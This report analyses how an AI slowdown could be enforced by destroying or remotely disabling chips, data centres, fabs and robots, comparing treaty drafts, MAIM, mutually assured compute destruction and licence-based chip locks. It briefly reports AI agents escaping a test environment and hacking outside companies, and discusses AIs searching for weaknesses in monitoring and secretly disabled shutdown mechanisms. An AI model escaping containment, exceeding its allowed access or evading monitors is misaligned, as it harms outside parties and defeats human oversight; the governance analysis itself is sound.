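# Enforcing an AI slowdown by destroying compute, chip factories or robots: reliability and the risk of false triggering

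## Background: what an AI slowdown would restrict and why destruction is proposed

An AI slowdown is a law or international agreement that holds the development of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, to a slower pace than their makers would choose. Rival states that make such an agreement need a way to respond to cheating. Several proposals include a destruction clause, under which a party that breaks the agreement has the computing hardware it depends on disabled or destroyed by another party, and perhaps also the factories and robots that could replace that hardware. In "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China have the means to destroy each other's new data centres. "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025) describes states deterring one another by threatening sabotage, which it calls Mutual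 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. All three start from the fact that frontier AI needs large, expensive and conspicuous machinery.

### What frontier AI runs on

Companies train a frontier model by using many thousands of specialised chips together for months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The same kind of chip then runs the finished model for customers and the company's own researchers. These chips are collectively called compute, and most of them are in data centres.

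*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that argues for a halt, describes the scale of AI computing as of mid-2025. One H100, a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia, cost about $30,000 and drew roughly as much power as an average American home. The largest data centres held hundreds of thousands of AI chips and so used about as much electricity as a small city. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, ten times as many as in March 2025.

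Few firms can supply this hardware. Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China design AI chips. A handful of companies own the factories that make the chips, called fabs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of Plan A, names TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The most advanced fabs depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that another country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the whole supply chain.

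### Why planners target chips and not algorithms

Inspectors can count chips. Satellites can spot a large data centre by its size, heat and power lines, and even one hidden inside a mountain would need power. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel generators would take about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and running 200,000 would take twenty. Smaller holdings leave sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that two cooperating governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

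That figure comes from the planners themselves, and nobody has tried the exercise. The remainder is also large in absolute terms. 1.5 percent of the projected 100 million H100-equivalents would be 1.5 million, while a cutting-edge training run in 2025 took something over 100,000 chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, responds to this in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that relative speed is what matters. A covert project, meaning a hidden programme on undeclared chips, would have so little compute that the declared projects would stay ahead of it, at least for some years.

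Algorithms can't be destroyed in this way. An algorithm here is a method for training or running a model, such as "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each word it processes. Once researchers know a method, they can remember it and keep any number of copies. "You can't really uninvent algorithms," Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours. The weights of a trained model are a file, which a violator can copy to another site before anyone reaches the data centre. Laws could still slow algorithmic research by restricting the people who do it, since those with the necessary skill may number only in the hundreds or low thousands, but such laws could not remove an algorithm that had already been discovered.

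Better algorithms also weaken any limit based on the number of chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would block training runs above a set amount of computation, such as 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a ceiling that regulators have considered. They concede that improved methods will let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a panel would have to keep lowering the ceiling. Destroying chips therefore reduces the speed and scale at which a violator can work, but leaves it with the methods it has learned.

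### Intelligence explosion and compute overhang

Most of these planners want to prevent an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Each improvement makes the systems better at research or more numerous, so the next improvement comes sooner. Kokotajlo particularly fears that people will lose control of the resulting systems and that whoever owns them will gain power over everyone else.

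Plan A would prohibit such an explosion but let the world go on building data centres. Kokotajlo favours this partly because more compute lets the economy grow. Abundant chips would also make it practical to use a safe design even if it were ten times less efficient than an unsafe one. He also thinks adding chips to familiar kinds of model is less risky than letting AI systems invent unfamiliar kinds.

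If the agreement collapses, everyone may resume the forbidden research with far more chips than they had when they stopped, and the resulting intelligence explosion will be much faster than the one they avoided. This stored-up potential is called a compute overhang. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares it to a city that halts a fire at its gates and meanwhile fills its streets with flammable structures. Davidson adds that methods which companies have published but may not use form a second overhang, because a defector could adopt them all at once. As chips spread, more companies and countries also acquire enough of them to start an explosion, and each then has a reason to go first for fear that another will.

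How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Davidson considers two cases. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, extra speed adds little harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, a slowdown that piles up chips and then fails creates the danger it was meant to avoid.

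Plan A is meant to keep progress reversible. In practice, this means destroying the chips built after the deal if the deal collapses, which would return the parties roughly to where they started. Davidson leans toward not building those chips at all, by freezing hardware and letting software advance slowly. Kokotajlo calls that a very reasonable alternative. A freeze would leave much less to destroy, although the chips that already exist would remain.

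### Why fabs and robots join the list

Destroying data centres delays a violator only by the rebuild time, the time it needs to replace them. A country with intact fabs can make new chips, so Forethought extends the list of targets to fabs and to the "AI-powered industrial capacity" that could rebuild them. In Plan A's later years, that capacity includes billions of robots.

The argument about robots applies to a future economy. Today, a destroyed fab would be hard to replace because ASML's machines and the related skills are scarce. Robots matter once they can rebuild fabs quickly, and by then they would also do much of the economy's other work. Plan A confines them to special economic zones that the rival could strike, and Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat in full would destroy most of the physical economy.

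### In what sense the slowdown is AI-enabled

The slowdown in Plan A restricts development of the next generation of AI while the current generation runs at full capacity. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and AI systems and robots produce most of what people consume. Destroying compute would therefore disrupt this production as well as AI research.

AI also helps with monitoring. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. For AI, those actions are too many and too fast for human inspectors to check alone. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything a given AI does and report anything suspicious to people. An attacker could also use these abilities. Forethought says a defector could set millions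 of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in the monitoring, and proposes guardrails on AI systems worldwide to block such searches.

The most radical use of AI would be to let highly reliable systems destroy data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. Davidson suggests this as a possible way to prevent hesitation.

### The chain of conditions

Forethought sets out three challenges for Plan A's threat: detecting a violation quickly, destroying the compute quickly, and actually choosing to do so. Davidson worries most about the choice. Rebuilding and war add two more. For a destruction clause to stop a violator, all of the following must hold:

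1. The other parties detect the violation in time.
2. Someone has the authority to order destruction, and uses it.
3. The destruction is complete enough that the surviving compute cannot finish the job.
4. Rebuilding is slow.
5. War does not follow.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions has a 0.8 probability of holding and that they are independent. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. To raise that to 0.8, each condition would need a probability of about 0.96. If four conditions stay at 0.8 and the fifth is only 0.2, the probability that all five hold falls to about 0.08.

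The conditions are not independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the overall probability of success. If all five always held or failed together, that probability would be 0.8, the same as for a single condition. If no two ever failed on the same occasion, their 0.2 chances of failure would add up to 1, and one of them would fail every time. Clear evidence of cheating raises the overall probability because it helps both detection and the decision to act. Other connections lower it. A strike sudden and thorough enough to be complete may also be alarming enough to start a war, and while officials spend hours confirming the evidence, the violator can copy its weights elsewhere. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have already held.

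A figure such as 0.33 is the chance of success once a violation has begun. The threat might still deter a violation, since a government could be unwilling to take a one-in-three risk of losing its data centres. But it could also accept that risk if it believed that superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage.

### False triggers and missed violations

A destruction clause can fail in two ways. A false trigger is destruction or disabling when no violation that warrants it has occurred. A missed violation is a real violation that the other parties do not detect or respond to in time.

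With evidence of a given quality, reducing the risk of a false trigger raises the risk of failing to stop a violator in time. For example, chips could be designed to stop working unless they receive a coded signal from the rival state, called a continue message. If they shut down minutes after the signal fails, a broken cable can halt the data centres of a country that has done nothing wrong. If they keep running for a week without the signal, a violator has a week to use them, and Davidson thinks that a delay of days could be fatal. Better monitoring can reduce both risks, but somebody must still decide how much suspicion is enough to act on.

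The parties may see the same facts and disagree about what they mean. Kokotajlo gives 80,000 Hours the example of a Chinese company that develops a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which American officials find frightening but the Chinese regulator finds acceptable. Plan A is designed to make destruction so costly that no government would resort to it over a tariff, or probably over a case like this one. That protects against false triggers, but Kokotajlo admits that governments might also hold back from destroying the data centres when a real danger looked unlikely.

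### The political situation in December 2026

No treaty limits the pace of frontier AI development, but the idea of limiting it has quickly entered ordinary politics. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On July 28, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

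Heads of AI laboratories have since made their own proposals. On November 30 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), one limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to train the next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

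*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress as of December 4, none of them law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest in restricting pace. It would let a federal body require companies to keep the growth of AI capabilities within limits, though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch", according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). That switch would let a company stop its own systems, whereas a destruction clause gives a rival the power to stop them.

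Washington and Beijing have less to build on. At a summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. If the agreement holds and destroying a rival's data centres counts as a major military operation, it would rule out a trigger that AI systems operate alone.

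## Choosing the form of the destruction clause

A drafter has to decide what the destruction is for before deciding who may destroy what. The threat of destruction can deter a government from cheating, but only if the government knows about it beforehand, and it has failed as a deterrent if anyone has to carry it out. Destruction can also stop a project by removing the violator's compute before the project finishes, which works equally well if the violator never took the threat seriously. A third aim is to restore the balance of hardware that existed before the agreement, which can mean destroying the compute of a country that complied.

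Existing proposals give these aims different weight. They also disagree about who does the destroying and whether the target has consented in advance.

### Force against outsiders and violators

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His example was a country outside the agreement, so the aim was to stop a project whose owner had not consented to any terms.

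*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar power in its draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025. Countries could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but Article V would give them 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities.

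Article V doesn't give anyone the right to destroy a rival's chips. Owners may scrap their own chips only under supervision, presumably so that nobody can hide working chips by reporting them as waste. But the article does gather the potential targets in a few known places. Scher and colleagues note that consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, and expect this to discourage a breakout, an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can intervene.

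The power to destroy comes from Article XII, on "Protective Actions". Any party may act, without asking the others first, on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target need not be a party to the treaty. The permitted measures include cyber operations, seizing chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physically disabling facilities that directly enable AI development. Article XII does not mention chip factories, but the last category seems broad enough to include them.

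The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. It must also publish a statement that identifies the targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but this promise doesn't cover countries that never signed.

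The trigger is broad because Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. A company that trained a model slightly too large would therefore meet that part of the test, and only the requirements of necessity and proportion would protect its data centre.

Article XI provides a slower process for disputes. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the complaining state is not satisfied, it can take the matter to an Executive Council, which can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act, but accept that no treaty can force governments to wait.

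The council's membership makes a large difference. In Scher and colleagues' paper, its first members are the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus. Either country could presumably block a finding against itself, so the council would be useful mainly against other countries. If the United States suspected China, it would have to act alone under Article XII, and it could then veto any finding that its action had been unjustified. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the council 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most of its decisions need only a majority, so a great power could lose the vote. This makes the review more forceful but also gives great powers a reason not to join.

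Article XV of the draft, on withdrawal, comes closest to destruction agreed in advance. A state may leave on 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions. The clause depends on the cooperation of a government that may be leaving in order to build what the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They list stronger mechanisms that states could adopt, such as kill switches in each other's clusters, chips that need continuing approval from several states, and data centres in third countries, but chose "minimal deterrence methods" instead.

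### Sabotage without a treaty

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires no signed agreement. "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines the trigger as "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". If a state racing towards superintelligence loses control of its AI, everyone suffers, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. Either prospect gives its rivals a reason to disrupt the project early, by anything from covert interference with a training run to physical damage.

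Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotaging a rival's bid for AI dominance is relatively easy. Their argument concerns what states could do and why they might want to, and it doesn't show that deterrence is working. For deterrence to work, a government must also know roughly which actions would provoke an attack, believe that its rivals would notice them, and expect to be left alone if it refrains. MAIM by itself provides none of these conditions. Each state decides for itself what counts as a bid for dominance, so a government that misjudges its rival's threshold may lose a data centre over a project it thought harmless.

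Barnett and Scher, who worked on the MIRI draft, consider such a world in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They call it "Threat of Sabotage", a future in which countries slow each other's AI development by sabotage and deterrence. They judge that every future they compare carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe except "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the capacity to stop dangerous AI work and agree to use it. The MIRI draft also relies on the threat of force, but it adds a published limit, a procedure for complaints and a promise to stop once the danger has passed, so that a government can stay safe by complying.

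MAIM is therefore more the situation in which any clause is drafted than an option drafters can choose. States that can sabotage one another before a treaty will still be able to if it collapses.

### Mutual vulnerability arranged in advance

Under Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), the United States and China would each make their own new hardware easy for the other to destroy. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the planners assume that neither government trusts the other, so the deal must be worth signing even for a party that expects its rival to cheat at every opportunity. The arrangement has these parts:

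1. Both governments declare their AI compute and take joint control of the supply of new chips. All chips go into secure data centres that each side can audit.
2. Each side keeps compute at its pre-deal level in cold storage, switched off. MACD does not threaten this reserve.
3. New American chips depend on continue messages from China, and new Chinese chips on continue messages from the United States.
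4. Each side builds its new data centres in a third country within the other's reach. In the scenario, American data centres go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada.
5. In later years, fabs and robots also go into zones within the rival's reach.

If the deal broke down, each side would stop sending messages to the other's chips and seize the data centres within its reach. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the staff there would presumably wreck their chips to keep them from the enemy, with the same result. Both sides would then be left with their cold storage. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods because someone might find a way around a technical switch. Foreign siting is cruder but harder to cheat, and he hopes it would make war less likely by keeping the destruction away from home territory.

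Kokotajlo's trigger differs from the one in the MIRI draft. He describes three situations in which the new data centres should be destroyed. In the first, a country starts an intelligence explosion and ignores all protests. In the second, the parties stop letting each other see what their data centres are doing. In the third, a conflict unrelated to AI breaks out, such as a war over Taiwan. In that case the parties may all have kept to the limits on AI, and destruction serves only to restore the earlier position. A clause with this aim must define when the agreement has ended as well as what counts as cheating, and it must make clear that a party may lose its data centres without being at fault.

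Davidson's figures in Forethought show why the planners care so much about restoring. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to the start of 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which implies a speed-up of 5² = 25 times by 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These are extrapolations from a rule of thumb, but even a much weaker relationship would leave little time to react. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* draws the related conclusion that a simple slowdown that ignores the build-up of chips is probably, but not reliably, better than nothing.

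The same growth makes restoration very hard to achieve. Pre-deal compute would be about 1 percent of the world total in 2033 and about 0.01 percent in 2040. If only 1 percent of the chips escaped destruction in 2040, the world would still have about a hundred times as much compute as before the deal.

Restoration would also favor the United States. According to Forethought, Plan A gives the United States 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent. The cold-storage reserves follow the older shares of 80, 8 and 12 percent. Carrying out MACD would therefore cut China's compute from a little over half of America's to a tenth, which gives Beijing a reason to hesitate before using its own threat. The old balance would return only in hardware, because China would keep what it had learned in the meantime, including the published algorithms and probably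 the latest chip technology.

MACD also does little against a covert project. Undeclared chips don't need continue messages and are not located in Mongolia or Canada. Destroying the violator's declared data centres would punish it, but the hidden project would continue. If the violator retaliated in kind, the declared projects on both sides would also lose most of the lead meant to make a covert project harmless. A government would still need the kind of force that the MIRI draft authorises against such a project.

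Enforcement is also harder when more than two powers can start an intelligence explosion. Davidson considers a case in which Europe has caught up and has placed some data centres where the United States could destroy them and others where only China could. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could instead work together to start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

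AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the whole of Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance that something like it will happen at 5 to 20 percent.

### An off-switch held in common

If there are several AI powers, an obvious option is to have them control the switch jointly. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal that extends MAIM, would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. It would at first make decisions on the model of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put six countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s. The licensing scheme that Scher and colleagues mention as an option would spread control in a similar way. Factories would build hardware locks into all new AI chips, which would need continuing approval from several parties to keep working. If a country left the agreement,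 the others could shut down its chips by withholding approval.

Under such a scheme, no country has to put its economy in the hands of one rival. But its reliability and the risk of false triggering depend heavily on how many members must agree. Suppose five states share the switch, and each would vote to use it with probability 0.8 after a real violation and 0.02 during a false alarm. The table gives the results if they judge independently.

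| Votes needed to shut down the chips | Chance of acting on a real violation | Chance of acting on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.008% |
| All five | 33% | Practically zero |

The majority rule's excellent results depend on governments judging independently, which real governments would not do. Allies would tend to vote together, all five might rely on the same faulty intelligence, and the accused state might have a vote. This would bring the majority's results closer to a single decision-maker's. Voting also takes time. The *Tentative Draft* allows its council 24 hours to seek consensus on urgent technical changes before it votes, which would be a long wait if an intelligence explosion could finish in a day.

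The clause's effect also depends on whether approval lapses by default. If chips stop unless council members renew the chips' licences, a deadlock shuts everything down, even when it comes from an unrelated dispute. If chips run until members vote to stop them, a violator can keep running its chips during a deadlock, and may escape a shutdown because one ally on the council stays away.

### Dismantling the hardware at the outset

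The remaining form, which AI researcher David Krueger proposed in April 2026, removes the hardware before anyone has broken the agreement. Daily AI News' *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* gives the main argument, that getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them would halt AI progress.

Here the agreement requires owners to destroy their own equipment under inspection, even if no one has cheated. No official has to interpret ambiguous evidence during a crisis or decide whether to strike a nuclear-armed rival. The agreement would still need force or sanctions against a country that secretly kept its chips or began to rebuild, but other countries would have longer to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence.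 Their proposed treaty would nevertheless let countries keep their chips, to preserve the use of existing AI and make the treaty easier to accept. They concede that this may leave too little time to stop a breakout.

Scher and colleagues point out that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays compensation, and they suggest using this power to gather chips into monitored sites. Using it to dismantle chips would have a high immediate cost. The estimated ten million H100-equivalents that existed in March 2025 would have cost about $300 billion at $30,000 each, and the stock has grown considerably since.

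A hidden cluster also matters more in a world without other AI hardware. A covert project with 100,000 chips is small next to the declared data centres of Plan A, but after a general dismantling it might be the largest AI project in the world, with no competitors and years to improve its algorithms. Dismantling therefore needs a more complete inventory at the start than MACD does, although it avoids MACD's need for near-perfect destruction at the end.

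Plan S is a shutdown scenario by the same team as Plan A. Kokotajlo recommends it to people whose main fear is that regulators will approve something dangerous, which is also his own greatest worry about Plan A. If nobody is developing more advanced AI, regulators cannot wrongly approve it. Such a shutdown can leave the chips in place, in which case an overhang remains. Removing the chips and fabs as well would make the shutdown much harder to reverse.

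Davidson's preferred hardware freeze is less drastic than dismantling because it leaves existing chips in place. Davidson concedes two drawbacks: software is more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects, and better algorithms are probably a less safe route to new capabilities than more chips. The argument for starting with a freeze is that it is easier to correct. Countries that regret a freeze can bring more compute online, though this takes time. Reversing a hardware build-up would mean destroying data centres and fabs that have become immensely valuable.

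### Matching the form to the agreement

| Form | Who destroys | What | Trigger | Prior consent | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force under a treaty | Any party, alone if necessary | AI hardware and facilities that enable AI development | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | Members only | Deter and stop |
| MAIM | Any rival with the means | The threatening project | A bid for dominance, as the rival sees it | None | Deter and stop |
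| MACD | The other great power | Compute built since the deal; later also fabs and robots | Grave violation or collapse of the deal | Yes, built into chips and siting | Deter and restore |
| Common off-switch | An international body or group of states | Chips that need its approval | A vote, or a failure to renew approval | Yes | Deter and stop |
| Dismantling | The owners, under inspection | Existing chips and fabs | Entry into force | Yes | Make a later violation slow |

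The strongest reason for treaty-based force is that it can be used against determined outsiders and covert projects even if they have agreed to nothing. Consent-based forms bind only the countries that have accepted them. MAIM has the same advantage and is available today, so it is relevant to the years before any treaty exists, but its undefined trigger makes it a poor model for a written clause.

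MACD suits two powers that want to keep building data centres but distrust each other too much to leave the extra compute beyond each other's reach. It is the only one of the five that directly addresses the overhang while letting hardware accumulate. A common off-switch becomes more attractive as other countries catch up, provided members can agree on a voting rule that works within hours. Dismantling suits governments that think any further development is too dangerous and would rather accept the whole loss at the start than rely on their successors to destroy a much larger economy.

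A treaty could combine several of these forms. The United States and China might arrange mutual vulnerability between themselves, authorise force against covert projects and outsiders, and freeze new construction until they had tested the switches and agreed on the sites. The order matters because a government can have a lock that needs its rival's approval built into new chips at the factory, but adding one to millions of installed chips requires the cooperation of everyone who owns them.

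## Disabling or destroying data centres and chips

Every form of the clause except dismantling depends on somebody being able to take away a violator's compute quickly. Rivals can disable the chips remotely, if the makers have built them to allow it, or they can destroy the chips or the buildings that supply them with power and cooling. Remote disabling injures nobody and could be finished within an hour, but nobody has yet done it at close to the scale an agreement would need. Physical destruction needs no new technology, and the 2026 war with Iran provided some evidence of what it does to large data centres.

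### How a licensed chip works

A continue message is in effect a licence that soon expires. Kokotajlo did not go into the engineering when he described the idea to 80,000 Hours. The obvious way to do it is with digital signatures, which already protect software updates and card payments:

1. The chip's maker builds in an identity number, a countdown and a verification key, which is a number the chip uses to check signatures.
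2. The rival government keeps the matching signing key secret. At regular intervals it signs a message that names the chip and permits it to work for a set time.
3. The chip checks the signature, which nobody can forge in any practical amount of time without the signing key. If the message is valid and new, the chip resets its countdown.
4. If the countdown reaches zero before another valid message arrives, the chip stops computing.

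The rival therefore disables the chip by not renewing its licence. The violator controls the building, so it could block a stop command by cutting the cable. But cutting the cable would also block new licences, and the chip would stop when its current one expired.

Chips keep running until their licences expire, so longer licences mean a longer delay. Suppose licences last a week and the chips renew them at evenly spread times. After the rival stops signing, half the chips will still be running three and a half days later, and the last will stop on the seventh day, which gives the violator the equivalent of three and a half days at full capacity. One-hour licences reduce this to half an hour, but an accidental loss of signal would then stop compliant data centres just as fast.

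Letting a chip's licence lapse stops the chip without damaging it, and a new licence starts it again. A mistake therefore loses some hours or days of work, whereas a mistaken airstrike would destroy the whole data centre. But the violator still has the chips and can spend months trying to revive them. Parties that want to eliminate the compute permanently would have to collect or destroy the chips afterwards.

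Rivals can also rehearse a licence lapse, which they can't do with a bombing. A rival might let the licences at one data centre run out for an hour every month and check that power consumption drops. Regular drills would reveal faulty equipment and poorly trained staff. They would be less useful for detecting a government that was preparing to cheat, since it could leave the licence lock working until the day it broke the agreement.

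### What each side has to trust

China would depend on a shutdown mechanism inside chips that American companies design and American operators maintain. Davidson warns in Forethought that a defector could secretly disable the mechanism before anyone tries to use it. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

Testing chips at random would help inspectors find missing or broken locks. If 1 percent of the chips lacked a working lock, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But inspectors would have to recognise the fault, and they would have to test installed chips as well as new ones, because someone could tamper with a chip after it was installed.

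The owner of the chips takes a different risk. The part that lets Beijing stop an American data centre could also do something else, such as leak data. Both governments could inspect the full design to check for this. Inspection would not weaken the lock, because a signature scheme relies on keeping the signing key secret, not the method.

The key then becomes a weak point, because the violator could write its own licences if it stole the key, and every chip that depended on the key would stop if the rival lost it. Dividing the key among several sites or officials reduces both risks, but it means more things have to work every time a licence falls due.

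The arrangement may also let each government shut down its own industry's chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A's rules would eventually let either China or the United States halt the chips in any covered data centre at any time. The US government could then stop an American company that had started an intelligence explosion without its approval, even if China did nothing.

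### How mature the technology is

According to a footnote in the same article, the technology might not be ready in time. Until it is, the data centres would have cruder kill switches or would "otherwise be easy to stop". Signatures are an old technique, but it is hard to build a lock that survives for years in the possession of a government with strong reasons to defeat it. No such lock is in general use on AI chips.

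Location verification, a related technology, is much further along. A trusted server sends a chip a request and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Google already tracks the location of AI chips across its own data centres, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a tracking law, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. Researchers at CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy centre, found timed signals more cost-effective than physical inspections, though they would supplement the signals with a small number of inspections.

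Nvidia built software of this kind in 2025 and planned to offer it as an optional update, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The world already had the equivalent of about ten million H100s by March 2025, so the tool still doesn't cover most AI chips.

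Monitoring what the chips are doing is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes involves building special verification hardware and installing it in the data centres. A lock that stops the chips would probably take at least as long to develop, since it must withstand the same adversary and also be safe to connect to a large part of the economy.

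### What the law would require

Congress is close to requiring location verification for exported AI chips, but not a kill switch. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American chips to China. The US House of Representatives' July 2025 draft (*Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have required location verification within a year of becoming law. It accepted methods including on-site audits, certificates from American operators and timed signals. A closing clause said the act did not direct the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch.

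The bill has since changed form several times. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding chip security to the annual defence bill, beginning with a federal assessment of possible mechanisms. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reports that on December 3 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence package. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It was not yet law as of December 4, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

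Even if the bill passes, the government would learn where a diverted chip was but could not turn it off. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to check that licence before connecting. This is much closer to a continue message. But a law written against smuggling would presumably leave the United States in control of the licences, whereas MACD needs China to control the licences for chips in American data centres, which no bill before Congress proposes.

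In August 2025, Nvidia objected to kill switches, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and arguing that they would damage trust in American technology (Taipei Times, 2025). It also said there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

The complaint about secrecy doesn't apply to a lock that both governments know about and have inspected, but hackers could still attack it. Anyone else who wants to stop most American AI computing could target the mechanism that lets Beijing do so, and the more chips share that mechanism, the more damage a successful attack would do.

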